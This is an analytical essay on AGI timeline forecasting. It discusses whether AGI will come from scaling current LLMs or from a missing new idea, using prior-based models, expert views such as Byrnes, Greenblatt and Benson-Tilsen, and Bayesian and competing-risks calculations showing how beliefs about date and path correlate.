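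Laplace's rule gives the very first attempt a 50% chance, which is far too high for AGI in 1956. Davidson replaced this with a much lower figure. If the chance in the first year was 1 in 100, for example, the probability of AGI by 2036 falls from 20% to about 9%. The formula is again *a*/(*a* + *t*), but *a* is now 164, as if the field had been failing for 164 years. Davidson also tried counting attempts by the amount of research or computing power, which gives recent years more weight. By Epoch AI's account, his central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036.

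Davidson's 8% leaves out the success of LLMs, arguably the most important evidence. This may not matter to someone who thinks LLMs are the wrong path to AGI, because they see that success as weak evidence about when AGI will come. For them, 8% is a reasonable starting point, but it averages over all the ways AGI might come, including the prosaic ones, so it doesn't measure how hard the missing idea is to find.

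### Counting the missing ideas

Waiting-time methods treat the obstacle as a single event. If AGI needs several new ideas, the forecast dates quickly become later. The table below covers a case in which researchers find the ideas one after another, averaging one every nine years, with each discovery equally likely to come at any time. The nine-year average is borrowed from Alexander as an illustration.

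| Ideas missing | Found within 9 years | Found within 20 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 89% | 6 years |
| 2 | 26% | 65% | 15 years |
| 3 | 8% | 38% | 24 years |
| 5 | 0.4% | 7% | 42 years |

The first column comes from the Poisson distribution, which describes how many random events fall within a fixed period. When one event is expected, the chance of none is 1/*e*, or 37%, so the chance of at least one is 63%. The chance of three or more is only 8%. A forecaster who thinks one, two and three missing ideas are equally likely should average the rows, which gives 33% for the next nine years. Nearly two thirds of that figure comes from the case where only one idea is missing.

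Much depends on whether the ideas have to come in order. If three separate groups could search for one idea each at the same time, with an average wait of nine years per idea, the chance that all three succeed within nine years would be 25%, three times the figure in the table. But if nobody can even state the third problem until the first two are solved, hiring more people won't help much.

The Median Group, a small research organisation, made the best-known attempt to base such a count on history. It listed major technical insights in AI, counting those at least as significant as the LSTM, the transformer's predecessor, and fitted a straight line to their accumulation since 1945. Users of its interactive model either guess what fraction of the total the field has already found or use a Pareto distribution, a heavy-tailed curve that allows for a very large total. The model assumes that computing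 power can't replace insights, so it is almost by definition a forecast of the non-prosaic path.

According to Epoch AI's review of timeline models, this one gives AGI a 4% chance by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, with a median after the year 3000. By 2020 the field had been collecting insights for about 75 years, so at the same pace it would have roughly fourteen times as many by 3000. The model therefore implies at least a 50% chance that AGI needs more than fourteen times the insights the field had by 2020.

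That's hard to believe, though the right multiple is also hard to determine. The number comes from the shape of the Pareto curve and has little to do with AI. When Epoch's staff rated five models for trustworthiness, they gave this one only 3% of their combined weight, against 28% for Davidson's and 50% for Cotra's. Epoch also notes that the straight line could be wrong in either direction, because the easiest insights may have come first but research effort has grown enormously.

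Counting ideas has another problem that better data wouldn't fix, because ideas vary in importance. Alexander's list has six landmarks for the whole history of the field, while a list of everything as important as the LSTM has many more. A forecaster who says "three ideas" needs to specify how important those ideas are and use the rate of discovery for ideas of that importance. Three ideas as important as deep learning would take decades at past rates, while three as important as chain-of-thought reasoning might take a few years and would probably leave the path prosaic.

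### Byrnes's argument from the brain

Byrnes expects the missing idea to be the learning algorithm of the human cortex. He thinks it is fairly simple because humans have only about 25,000 genes, which also have to specify everything else in the body, from hair follicles to the inner machinery of cells. He adds that not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees, yet the human brain went on to produce science, computers and rockets without any change to its design, even though these have no obvious connection to life on the African savannah.

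This is a good argument that the algorithm has a short description, but a weaker argument about when researchers will find it, because a short algorithm can still be hard to find. Ryan Greenblatt thinks the core of a modern LLM is simple enough to explain in a guide of about thirty pages, but that it still took many years of research to develop. He also thinks the brain looks considerably more complicated than an LLM.

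Byrnes expects the algorithm to need very little computation. He guesses that a single consumer gaming card could run a human-level AGI at human speed, and even train one from scratch. He estimates that training would take a thousandth of the computation used for LLMs in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so his estimate comes to about 2 × 10²² FLOP, less than the 10²³ that went into GPT-3. One commenter objected that a brain has about 100 trillion synapses. If each corresponds to a one-byte parameter, the network needs 100 terabytes of memory, thousands of times what a gaming card holds. But nobody knows whether a program would have to store something for every synapse.

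If Byrnes is even roughly right, hardware stopped being the obstacle some time ago, and trends in computing power are almost useless for predicting when AGI will come. He therefore bases his date on judgment rather than a model. In 2025 he estimated that the new paradigm, and the superintelligence he expects soon after it, were probably 5 to 25 years away, or between 2030 and 2050.

He defends the early end by pointing to how fast the field has moved. LLMs went from not existing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, and deep learning was still a marginal field in 2012. He defends the late end by saying he sees no reason to be confident that researchers will solve a hard problem by 2050 just because they are trying. Given the state of the research, he doubts that it will take less than five years, but he doesn't rule that out. The wide range reflects how little he can know. It rests mostly on his sense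 of the pace of research, and the argument from the cortex does little to narrow it.

The most natural objection is that somebody would have found such a powerful and cheap algorithm already, given how much money it would make. Byrnes concedes that hugely profitable inventions rarely go undiscovered for years after they become possible, but some do. People carried heavy suitcases for a long time before anyone put wheels on them, and nothing obvious prevented Bitcoin from appearing years earlier. The Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, remains unproven despite a long-standing million-dollar prize. An answer that takes a long time to find may still be simple. Byrnes's best reply is still the cortex, whose algorithm nobody has found despite decades of work.

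Greenblatt thinks Byrnes has answered the weaker form of the objection. In Greenblatt's own version, somebody should have an early, weak form of a new paradigm before anyone has the complete algorithm. This early form would already be useful, and developers could add it to LLMs or run it on far more hardware. Another commenter supports this by arguing that evolution works in small steps, so it must have built the brain's algorithm from many separately useful parts.

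Byrnes replies that people wouldn't notice the partial versions until they beat LLMs at something, and he thinks at most about thirty person-years of work would remain by then. Useful parts could also be of no use to engineers until they have all of them. Someone who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may find that nothing moves until the last piece is in place, even though its inventors built it up from simpler machines that all worked.

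Greenblatt and Byrnes disagree about how much the absence of impressive brain-like systems should affect timeline estimates. Greenblatt argues that it makes advanced brain-like AI unlikely within the next couple of years, while Byrnes argues that it is very weak evidence, because the field would look much the same one year before the discovery as twenty years before it. Greenblatt's view seems closer to how most technologies have developed, but a single algorithm may not follow that pattern.

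### The price of a lifetime's computation

Computing power can also matter on a non-prosaic path, because researchers need it to test ideas. Greenblatt estimated in 2025 that a human brain performs very roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP over a lifetime, and that this much computation cost about $200,000. He expected the price to fall to about $30,000 within five years. Until recently, only a large organisation could afford one training run of that size. Soon a university group will be able to afford many. If researchers tend to find the right algorithm once they can run many experiments at roughly human scale, the field has just entered the period in which to expect it.

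Greenblatt's figure is far below the 10²⁸ FLOP typical of Cotra's lifetime anchor. It corresponds to about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for 32 years, with no allowance for software that learns less efficiently than a brain. It is even slightly below the low end of Cotra's range for this anchor, which Epoch AI puts at 10²⁴ FLOP. But the conclusion largely holds even if the requirement is much higher. At Greenblatt's 2025 price, 10²⁸ FLOP would cost about $7 billion, which the largest AI companies can afford, though not as a routine experiment.

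A sceptic in the same discussion asked why one lifetime should be the relevant quantity, when producing the brain through evolution took vastly more computation. Greenblatt gave evolution less weight because it is so inefficient. The sceptic answered that evolution also drew on far more data than any one person does. That point is fair and also applies to Byrnes. Evolution has already shaped what a newborn's brain finds rewarding and how it learns, so an engineer who wants to skip evolution's search has to know what the search found.

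Greenblatt did not think cheap computation alone justified more than about a 25% chance of AGI within ten years, and he put the chance at around 20% if LLM progress stalled. The 20% estimate is one of the few published numbers for the case where the prosaic path fails. It is two and a half times Davidson's 8%, which covers a period several years longer.

### Benson-Tilsen's case for a long wait

More computing power brings AGI closer only if computing power was the input in short supply. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, another AI safety researcher, thinks the scarce input is original thought about what intelligence is, and that the amount of it has barely grown. The field has hired many people, but most of them scale up and vary existing methods, and they tend to think alike. Many of the ideas also have to come one after another. This directly answers Alexander, who relies on the growing number of researchers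 to keep big advances coming.

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a dialogue with fellow researcher Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that general intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas, and that a computer doesn't contain them by default, any more than a pile of steel is a bridge by chance. He sees no strong evidence that people have most of these ideas. Without such evidence, he thinks a forecaster should be fairly uncertain about the date and spread the probability over a long period.

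His evidence is the performance of LLMs, which he interprets differently from most people. When a person talks sensibly about an area of mathematics, we assume they could also recognise its structures in a new setting and adapt them. He thinks that assumption fails for LLMs, because developers train them on tasks that are short, easy to score and well represented in the data. He also argues that children mostly work out for themselves what a chair is and then learn the word for it, whereas models learn mainly from what people have written. Even in mathematics, people leave out of their writing nearly all the false starts and small judgments that led to the result.

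Benson-Tilsen first gave probabilities in 2023, reluctantly. He put 3–10% on AGI in the following 10 to 15 years and 40–45% on the 45 years after that, with a median of around 2075. His definition of AGI is demanding: a system that affects the world on the scale that humanity does and by the same means, finding things out. He suggested that a proper model might start from a mixture of Erlang distributions, the curves that give the waiting times in the table of missing ideas above, and stretch them according to how many people are doing original research. He later said he still held basically the same view. In the 2025 dialogue, he put the chance that the AI companies' current work leads to AGI by 2030 at under 4%, which is consistent with his earlier figures.

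Demski, who put the chance of AGI by 2030 at roughly 50% or higher, accepted many of these criticisms of LLMs but doubted that the gaps were so deep. AI companies had already changed course twice when a method stopped producing gains, first by training on human ratings and then by training on problems with checkable answers, and he expected more such changes. He also pointed to the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on about as much text as a person encounters. By changing the architecture and training on the same data repeatedly, entrants got transformers to roughly the level of GPT-2. Demski took this to suggest that LLMs' need for huge amounts of data isn't fundamental. Benson-Tilsen wasn't persuaded, because GPT-2 was much worse than current models.

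A participant in an earlier discussion had compared AI research to whack-a-mole, because each solved problem reveals another unforeseen one. Demski answered that developers can keep trying for as long as they like, since they lose only time and money when an attempt at a more capable system fails. He thought AI could also take over the routine parts of research, which would give people more time to think and bring the next paradigm sooner. Benson-Tilsen agreed that this would help, but doubted that it would more than double the speed of the research that matters. In his view, most researchers never have an idea of the required depth and a lucky few have only one, so ten times as much free time wouldn't produce ten times as many such ideas.

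Both positions are hard to test. The two changes of course Demski cites are real, but both are prosaic by the new-idea standard, so they show that companies can adapt known methods but not that they can find unknown ones. Benson-Tilsen's claim that several deep ideas are missing rests partly on the weaknesses of models from 2025 and earlier. He resists naming a precise task that would change his mind, because a model might pass it for some uninteresting reason. That's a reasonable worry about benchmarks, but it makes his estimate slow to correct. Demski admitted that the available arguments settle very little. His median had shifted between single-digit years and decades, depending on whom he had talked to most recently.

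### From invention to use

Once researchers find the idea, they still have to turn it into a working system, and the time this takes has varied widely. On Alexander's list, 43 years separate the multi-layer perceptron from modern deep learning, and for much of that time computers were too slow and datasets too small to show what many-layered networks could do. The transformer led to ChatGPT in five years.

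Alexander argues that the next delay could be much shorter. Developers spent most of those five years scaling up, and they have now done that. If somebody invents a new paradigm in 2030, any leading company willing to bet on it could quickly give it enough computation to train a network the size of a human brain. Byrnes makes the same argument and also points to the large pool of engineers who now know how to run training across thousands of chips. He expects superintelligence at most about two years after the stage when the new paradigm still looks irrelevant to AGI.

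The length of the delay between the advance and the resulting system changes the final date by a few years. Alexander's median date for an advance as big as the transformer is 2035. With a one-year delay, the system arrives in 2036, and with the transformer's five-year delay, it arrives in 2040. The same delays move his 25% date from 2029 to 2030 or 2034, a proportionally larger change.

There are reasons to expect more than a year. Today's chips are designed for the arithmetic LLMs do, and a sufficiently different algorithm might run badly on them. Greenblatt expects the first version of a brain-like algorithm to be perhaps a thousand times less efficient than a brain, and he thinks closing that gap would take substantial work even after the main idea was public. He also notes that game-playing programs took many years to progress from matching a decent human player to beating the best.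 However, large clusters partly make up for inefficiency. He expects somebody to automate much of AI research with a wasteful version on a big cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

A new idea also needs companies willing to pursue it, and Alexander expects the leading ones to avoid the risk of an unproven paradigm as long as LLMs keep improving with scale. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles that test AI systems on unfamiliar problems, goes further, blaming OpenAI for setting back progress toward AGI by five to ten years, because excitement about LLMs drew attention away from everything else and companies stopped publishing their research. If he is right, investment in the prosaic path slows the non-prosaic one for as long as the boom lasts.

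Alexander thinks this would change fast if scaling stopped working. The companies already have proposals for new paradigms, and he expects that after a few months of confusion they would find one that works and continue from where LLMs had stopped, at about the same rate. A forecaster could then extrapolate the LLM trend and get roughly the right date on either path. This assumes that one of the existing proposals works. If one does, the missing idea was arguably known all along, and the path was closer to prosaic than it looked. If none does, idle clusters will shorten the last stage of the wait, but forecasters can't use them to predict when that stage will start.

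## Why beliefs about date and path are correlated

If current methods are enough for AGI, it is most likely to arrive in the next few years, because developers are adding computing power faster than they can sustain. If AGI needs an idea no one has had yet, the likely dates are spread over decades. Evidence that current methods are enough should therefore make a forecaster put more probability on the next few years, and a forecaster who assumes AGI will arrive in that period should think it more likely that current methods are enough.

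Christiano made this connection in 2016, while arguing for research on aligning prosaic AGI. He thought prosaic AGI was much more probable if powerful AI arrived relatively soon. In the other direction, he thought that if prosaic AGI is possible, there was a significant chance of broadly human-level AGI within 10 to 20 years, or by some point between 2026 and 2036. Both claims follow from Bayes' theorem under fairly ordinary assumptions, though he didn't calculate anything.

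### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance to *S*, the statement that current methods suffice for AGI. (All figures here are invented.) If *S* is true, the forecaster thinks AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, 85% by the end of 2035 and 95% by the end of 2045. If *S* is false, the chances by those dates are 10%, 30% and 60%. For simplicity, any AGI that arrives if *S* is true counts as prosaic, although someone could still reach AGI first through a new idea.

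Bayes' theorem gives the probability of *S* once AGI has arrived in some period:

P(*S* | arrival) = P(*S*) × P(arrival | *S*) / [P(*S*) × P(arrival | *S*) + P(not *S*) × P(arrival | not *S*)].

For an arrival by the end of 2030, the numerator is 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.30. The denominator adds the non-prosaic arrivals, 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05, for a total of 0.35, so the answer is 0.30/0.35, or 86%. For a later period, the forecaster needs the chance that AGI arrives within that period. For 2031–35, this is 85% − 60% = 25% if *S* is true and 30% − 10% = 20% if it is false.

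| AGI arrives | Chance if *S* is true | Chance if *S* is false | Prosaic arrivals | Non-prosaic arrivals | Prosaic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2030 | 60% | 10% | 30% | 5% | 86% |
| 2031–35 | 25% | 20% | 12.5% | 10% | 56% |
| 2036–45 | 10% | 30% | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| Later or never | 5% | 40% | 2.5% | 20% | – |

This forecaster would be fairly sure that the path was prosaic if AGI arrived early, and would think it probably wasn't if AGI arrived late. An arrival between 2031 and 2035 would barely change their mind, since 56% is close to the 50% they started with. Christiano's claim therefore depends on what "soon" means, and in 2016 he drew the line at roughly 15 years, or 2031. If the forecaster learns only that AGI arrived by 2035, the first two rows combined give a 74% chance that the path was prosaic. That is somewhat higher than the 65% or so that Greenblatt gave in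 2025 for LLMs being the key paradigm if AGI comes before 2035.

The calculation is easier in odds. The forecaster starts at 1 to 1 and multiplies by the ratio of the two chances of an arrival by 2030, 60 to 10, to get 6 to 1, or 86%. The ratio doesn't depend on the starting probability, so people who disagree about *S* can use it too. Someone who gives *S* only 10%, the lower bound Christiano stated in 2016, starts at 1 to 9. If they accept the example's other figures, an arrival by 2030 moves them to 6 to 9, or 40%. They can therefore think prosaic AGI is unlikely and still agree that it becomes much more likely if AGI comes soon.

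The forecaster can use the same numbers to reason from path to date. The forecaster initially gives AGI a 35% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. Proof that current methods suffice would raise this to 60%, and proof that they don't would lower it to 10%. If the probability is spread evenly within each period, the forecaster's median date is 2034. It would move to 2030 on learning that *S* is true and to 2042 on learning that it is false.

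If an early date makes the prosaic path more likely, then ruling out the prosaic path must make an early date less likely. When AI Impacts asked Christiano in 2019 to suppose that prosaic AI would not lead to AGI, he said he expected that his "timelines views will shift a lot" but had no strong view on whether they would become shorter or longer. This is slightly puzzling, because his 2016 claim implies that the chance of an early date should go down.

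His remark that the effect would depend on the nature of the update probably explains this. People could learn that the path isn't prosaic by watching current methods stall for years or by seeing a rival method suddenly work. A working rival would also be evidence for an earlier date, which could easily outweigh the delay implied by losing the prosaic path. The example above considers only the fact that current methods fall short, without specifying how anyone found out.

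### Where the correlation comes from

The example assumes that AGI is six times as likely by 2030 if current methods suffice. Part of the reason to expect a gap like this is that on a non-prosaic path, somebody has to find the idea before developers can build anything with it. Suppose the idea takes nine years to find on average, counting from October 2026, with the same chance of turning up each month until it is found. The chance that somebody finds it by the end of 2030 is 38%. But if developers then need three years to turn it into AGI, the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 is only 13%, because the idea has to be found by the end of 2027. The same three years matter much less for later dates, lowering the chance for the end of 2035 from 64% to 50%.

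How hard it is to build general intelligence also affects both the path and the date. If it takes only a few ideas, the field is more likely to have all of them already, and it would probably find a missing one fairly quickly. If it takes many, as Benson-Tilsen argues, current methods are more likely to fall short and the wait is likely to be long. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* cites the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who wrote that machine learning models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". If he is right, less remains to be discovered, which makes both the prosaic path and an early date more likely.

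Difficulty can't explain the whole correlation, though. Byrnes thinks the core of intelligence is fairly simple but that LLMs lack it. In his view, that simplicity means superintelligence will come quickly once somebody finds the core, but it doesn't make current methods more likely to work.

Some of the correlation comes from the evidence people use. Another commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* says that the success of LLMs is the only reason anybody has very short timelines. If LLMs won't scale to AGI, the commenter sees no compelling reason to expect a much better paradigm within five or ten years, since neuroscientists have long been looking for the brain's core algorithm. "The only reason" is too strong, because computing power has also become cheap enough for many experiments at the scale of a human lifetime. But the general point is right, since most people who expect AGI by 2030 and most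 people who expect it to come from LLMs are relying on the same test results. If models did well on those tests mainly because developers trained them on similar tasks, discovering this would weaken both beliefs at once, without any change in the technology.

### Two independent clocks

Date and path would be correlated even if progress on the prosaic path were independent of the search for new ideas. Suppose scaling and refinement would reach AGI at one unknown time, and a new idea would reach it at another. The earlier of the two sets both the date AGI arrives and the path that led to it.

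Statisticians call this a competing risks model, and medical researchers use it for patients who could die of several different causes. *Understanding competing risks* (Allignol, Schumacher and colleagues, 2011) describes it as a simulation with two steps. The first step randomly draws the time of the event using the total hazard, which is the sum of the hazard rates for each cause. The second step picks the cause at random, where each cause's probability is its hazard rate at that time divided by the total.

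Suppose the prosaic hazard rate is 12% a year before 2030 and 3% a year afterwards, while the non-prosaic rate is always 3%. These figures are also invented, but the drop reflects limits on money, chips and electricity that could slow the growth of computing power around then. If AGI arrives before 2030, the chance that it is prosaic is 12/(12 + 3), or 80%. If it arrives later, the chance is 3/(3 + 3), or 50%. Neither path affects the other in this example, and the prosaic share falls only because the prosaic rate drops.

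The correlation would disappear if the two hazard rates always stayed in the same proportion. Dewan and Kulathinal (2007), in *On Testing Dependence between Time to Failure and Cause of Failure*, prove the general rule. Let *T* be the date and let φ(*t*) be the probability that the path will turn out to be prosaic, given that AGI hasn't arrived by time *t*. Then

P(*T* ≥ *t* and prosaic) = φ(*t*) × P(*T* ≥ *t*).

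Date and path are independent if and only if φ(*t*) is the same at every *t*, in which case the right-hand side is an overall probability for the path multiplied by a probability for the date. In the clock example, φ falls from 62% at the start of 2027 to 50% at the start of 2030, so the date carries information about the path.

The assumption that a slowdown affects only the prosaic clock is doubtful. Researchers need computing power to test new ideas, so the non-prosaic clock could slow down too. But a commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* thinks limits on computing power would bring AGI sooner, because companies that couldn't train bigger models would have to innovate. The table again uses invented figures to show how much these possibilities matter.

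| What happens from 2030 | Prosaic hazard rate | Non-prosaic hazard rate | Prosaic share before 2030 | Prosaic share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only scaling slows | 3% | 3% | 80% | 50% |
| The search for ideas slows in proportion | 3% | 0.75% | 80% | 80% |
| Companies move into the search for ideas | 3% | 6% | 80% | 33% |

If progress on both paths slows by the same factor, AGI comes later, but a late date is no longer evidence against the prosaic path. If companies move their researchers and chips into the search for new ideas, date and path become more strongly correlated than they would be if the two paths progressed independently.

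Observing the arrival of AGI won't settle this, because it won't show when the other path would have led there. Hospital records similarly show when a patient died and of what, but not when another disease would have killed the same patient. Allignol and colleagues note that the dependence between such hidden times generally can't be identified from the data. Their example had over a thousand patients, whereas AGI will arrive for the first time only once. The two hazard rates are enough to predict the date and path of that first arrival, but the hidden dependence matters for estimating how much longer a new idea would take if scaling failed.

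### An early discovery

The correlation is weakest if somebody could find a new idea and turn it into AGI almost as fast as developers could get there by scaling. The history of deep learning gives some idea of how long that could take. In 2012 AlexNet showed what deep networks could do with images. The software researchers now use to train networks, such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, came out in 2015 and 2016, and Google's first chips for neural networks appeared in 2016. By 2019, seven years after AlexNet, OpenAI had trained GPT-2, a billion-parameter model.

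A new family of algorithms might take less time to develop than deep learning did, because the data centres, engineers and investors are already in place. If somebody published the key result next year, eight years would be enough to repeat the progress from AlexNet to GPT-2, though two would be very fast, so non-prosaic AGI by 2035 seems possible.

But GPT-2 was a long way from AGI. AlexNet is now fourteen years old and the transformer is nine, and neither has led to AGI yet. Anyone who uses these examples to argue for an early date for non-prosaic AGI has to explain why the next idea would need much less development.

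Byrnes's explanation is that once people broadly understand how the brain works things out, they will be able to draw on about 100,000 existing neuroscience papers for the details whenever they get stuck. He also expects training from scratch to adult human level to take maybe a couple of weeks, because researchers would run many experiences in parallel and speed up the algorithm before attempting a long run. He wouldn't rule out a system going from apparently irrelevant to superintelligent in a single training run.

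If all this is right, almost none of the development time that ruled out most of the early dates in the nine-year illustration would be needed. Someone still has to find the idea itself, and Byrnes doubts that this will happen within five years. A non-prosaic path is therefore more plausible on his argument in the early 2030s than in the next two or three years.

The arrival date is evidence about the path only for people who are unsure about the path. If someone gives the prosaic path a probability of zero, it stays at zero under Bayes' theorem, whatever the date. Byrnes, for example, believes that LLMs will never scale to superintelligence, with or without further training and tools, so he would expect an arrival in either 2029 or 2049 to be non-prosaic.

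### Slow scaling

The correlation also weakens if current methods suffice but take a long time to get there. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model of this case. They let METR's time horizon depend on effective compute. They then assumed that improvements in algorithms come from experiments, which also need computing power. If training and experiments grow together, the model reduces to

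growth of the time horizon = *ε* × (1 + *λ*/*β*) × growth of computing power.

Here *ε* measures how strongly the time horizon responds to effective compute, *λ* how strongly research responds to more experiments, and *β* how quickly new improvements become harder to find. If all three stay constant, halving the growth of computing power also halves the growth of the time horizon, because a slowdown in chips slows both training and the discovery of better algorithms.

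To check whether *ε* is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, where the algorithms stay nearly the same. Over about four orders of magnitude of training compute, the logarithm of the horizon rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. A single slope for all 30 data points explained about 91% of the remaining variation, or 95% after correcting for how efficiently each model's training used its compute. The line flattened somewhat at the high end, and they don't consider two families decisive evidence.

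They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, which slow down after about 2028. The projected date for a one-month horizon at 50% reliability moved from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the date was seven years later than the simple trend implied. Delays are longer for harder targets because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

The dates already look too late, because horizons have recently been doubling faster than the seven months in the paper's data. Starting from 16 hours in spring 2026, a working month of about 167 hours is 3.4 doublings away, which takes until mid-2027 at four months each or spring 2028 at seven. AI systems could therefore reach that target before the slowdown starts. The paper's model also excludes AI systems that speed up research without more computing power, and such systems would bring every date forward. But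 its main lesson applies to any target that is still far away in 2028, and AGI may well be one.

To include slow scaling in the worked example, the forecaster can lower the chances of arrival by 2030, 2035 and 2045 in a world where current methods suffice from 60%, 85% and 95% to, say, 35%, 60% and 90%. An arrival by 2030 is then 78% likely to be prosaic, down from 86%, and an arrival in 2036–45 is 50% likely to be prosaic, up from 25%. The early part of Christiano's claim holds almost as strongly, but a late arrival is no longer evidence about the path.

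If scaling is slow enough, the correlation can reverse, making an early arrival less likely to be prosaic than a later one. Cotra and Karnofsky thought a new idea might well bring AGI before brute-force training became affordable. Suppose the prosaic hazard rate is 1% a year until 2040 and 10% afterwards, while the non-prosaic rate stays at 3%. An arrival before 2040 is then only 25% likely to be prosaic, and a later one is 77% likely to be. These rates fit Cotra's evolution anchor but fit the recent pace of LLM progress poorly, so few people who expect prosaic AGI today would accept them. The example still shows that the correlation depends on which path is faster, not on anything special about new ideas.

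### A new paradigm that costs no time

Alexander expects any replacement for LLMs to continue from where they stop, at about the same rate. He writes on Astral Codex Ten that past paradigm changes let scaling continue after the old paradigm stopped turning extra scale into results efficiently. If the change takes only a few months, the dates would be almost the same on either path. In the worked example, the chances in a world where current methods don't suffice would then also be about 60%, 85% and 95%, and the prosaic share would be 50% in every row.

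Much of the correlation remains under his more cautious figure, a 25% chance that an advance as big as the transformer comes within three years. Even on the generous assumption that every such advance led to AGI by the end of 2030, the forecaster would only raise the non-prosaic chance in the first row from 10% to 25%. If AGI did arrive by then, the chance that it came by the prosaic path would still be 60/85, or 71%.

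We should also expect some correlation even if switching paradigms takes no time, because the further AGI is from today's models, the more likely LLMs are to stop improving before they reach it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that they stop during each tenfold increase in effective compute, and that a replacement continues from the same point whenever that happens. If AGI needs two more tenfold increases, the probability that LLMs get there is 0.9², or 81%. If it needs ten, the probability is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. At the recent rate of about one tenfold increase a year, AGI would arrive around 2028 in the first case and 2036 in the second. Switching paradigms wouldn't delay AGI in either case, but a switch is much more likely to be needed in the second.

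So Alexander has a strong argument that someone who doubts LLMs shouldn't conclude that AGI is far away. His argument that the date of AGI is no evidence about the path to it is weaker, because it requires new paradigms to be quick to adopt and LLMs to be as likely to fail if AGI is near as if it is far away.

### When LLMs find the missing idea

LLMs that fall short of AGI might still discover the idea needed to build it. That path is non-prosaic but could be nearly as fast as a prosaic one. In the discussion of *Foom & Doom 1*, the commenter who attributes short timelines to LLMs similarly argues that LLMs would presumably have to surpass the level of a human researcher before they could invent a better paradigm, as some fear they will.

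The effect on the correlation depends on which milestone the forecaster is dating. Suppose this possibility raises the chance of AGI by 2030 in a world where current methods don't suffice from 10% to 34%. (This figure is also invented.) The prosaic share of arrivals by 2030 would drop from 86% to 60/94, or 64%. But most of the non-prosaic arrivals would now depend on LLMs too. If we count those with the prosaic ones, current methods would determine the date of 89% of arrivals by 2030. For a forecaster who dates the automation of AI research instead of AGI, an early date would still be closely connected to current methods.

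Two forecasters could therefore expect the same events in 2029 and still report opposite paths, because they are thinking about different milestones. Someone mainly interested in when AI begins to do research for itself can reasonably call the whole sequence prosaic. Byrnes doubts that LLMs will discover the new paradigm, but says he isn't sure he would care if they did. He wants to know what happens after the paradigm changes, and he regards earlier AI systems as a lesser problem.

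### One forecaster and many

Everything above concerns a single forecaster's beliefs. Across forecasters, people who believe in the prosaic path will often have earlier dates than people who don't. Two forecasters might accept the chances in the worked example but disagree about *S*, with the believer giving it 80% and the doubter 20%. The believer's chance of AGI by the end of 2030 is then 50%, and the doubter's is 20%. Their median dates are 2030 and 2039, respectively.

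But beliefs about date and path can be correlated across forecasters without being correlated within any one forecaster's beliefs. Suppose one forecaster is certain that current methods suffice and expects AGI around 2030, while another is certain that they don't and expects it around 2042. A survey of the two would show a perfect relationship between path and date, but neither would learn anything about the path from the date AGI arrived, because both are already certain about the path. Conversely, if every forecaster held the beliefs in the worked example, a survey would find no differences between them to correlate, even though each should revise their beliefs about the path if AGI arrived early.

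The relationship also depends on who is asked and when. In 2021, Karnofsky was more open to the prosaic path than Yudkowsky but had the later timeline. Others have a view on the path but not much of one on the date. *A Bear Case*, a forecast written when GPT-4.5 was new, predicts that no known way of improving AI will be enough to reach AGI, but says it isn't really a timeline because its author doesn't know the timings.

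Byrnes complains that many people believe either that LLMs will reach AGI within a couple of years or that AGI is just hype. These people exaggerate a real correlation by assuming that a non-prosaic path barely exists. In the worked example, a forecaster who became certain that current methods aren't enough would still give AGI a 30% chance by 2035 and a 60% chance by 2045.

A forecaster who relies on a group's opinions can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose someone becomes more confident in the prosaic path because many researchers expect AGI by 2030. If those researchers arrived at 2030 by extrapolating LLM progress, they had already assumed the prosaic path, so their dates are mostly a restatement of that assumption. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen thinks people working to reduce existential risk put too much effort into plans that only help if AGI comes within ten years. If he is right, a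 survey of that group would show a close link between expecting AGI early and expecting it to come from current methods, but this link would be better evidence of what the group assumes than of how AGI will arrive.

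## What forecasters say about date and path

Few forecasters have published numbers on both date and path. Ryan Greenblatt came close in his 2025 reply to Byrnes. Conditional on AGI arriving before 2035, he gave about a 65% chance that "LLMs basically scaled to AGI" and were the key paradigm. He counted reinforcement learning on top of an LLM as part of that paradigm, and by AGI he meant the full automation of AI research. He gave perhaps a 30% chance that superintelligence would also come basically from scaling LLMs.

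The two figures are compatible because they concern different milestones. LLMs might automate AI research, and the automated researchers might then invent another method that leads to superintelligence. Greenblatt didn't say whether the 30% also assumes AGI before 2035. If it does, LLMs go on to reach superintelligence in 30 of every 65 cases in which they reach AGI, and another method takes over in the other 35. He also guessed that a sudden jump, worth at least two years of ordinary progress, had a 10% chance of happening before AI can fully automate AI research and a 20% chance of happening at any point before AI is vastly superhuman. About half the chance of such a jump therefore comes after AI can fully automate the research.

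Greenblatt said his view behind these numbers was not very well considered and might change substantially on reflection, though he found it hard to imagine the 65% going above 90% or below 30%. He was even more confused about the figure for superintelligence.

The 65% alone doesn't show whether he thinks date and path are correlated, because he didn't give a figure for AGI arriving after 2035. A reader who replied came closer to stating a correlation. The reader wanted to move the cut-off to 2030 or 2032, when limits on computing power and text should start to slow scaling. If LLMs haven't automated AI research by then, the reader would take that as strong evidence that AGI needs a new paradigm.

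### A survey about path

The most quoted survey figure on the path comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, which surveyed its community for a March 2025 report on the future of AI research (AAAI 2025). 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. The survey had 475 respondents, of whom about two thirds were academics, 19% worked in corporate research, and roughly a fifth were students.

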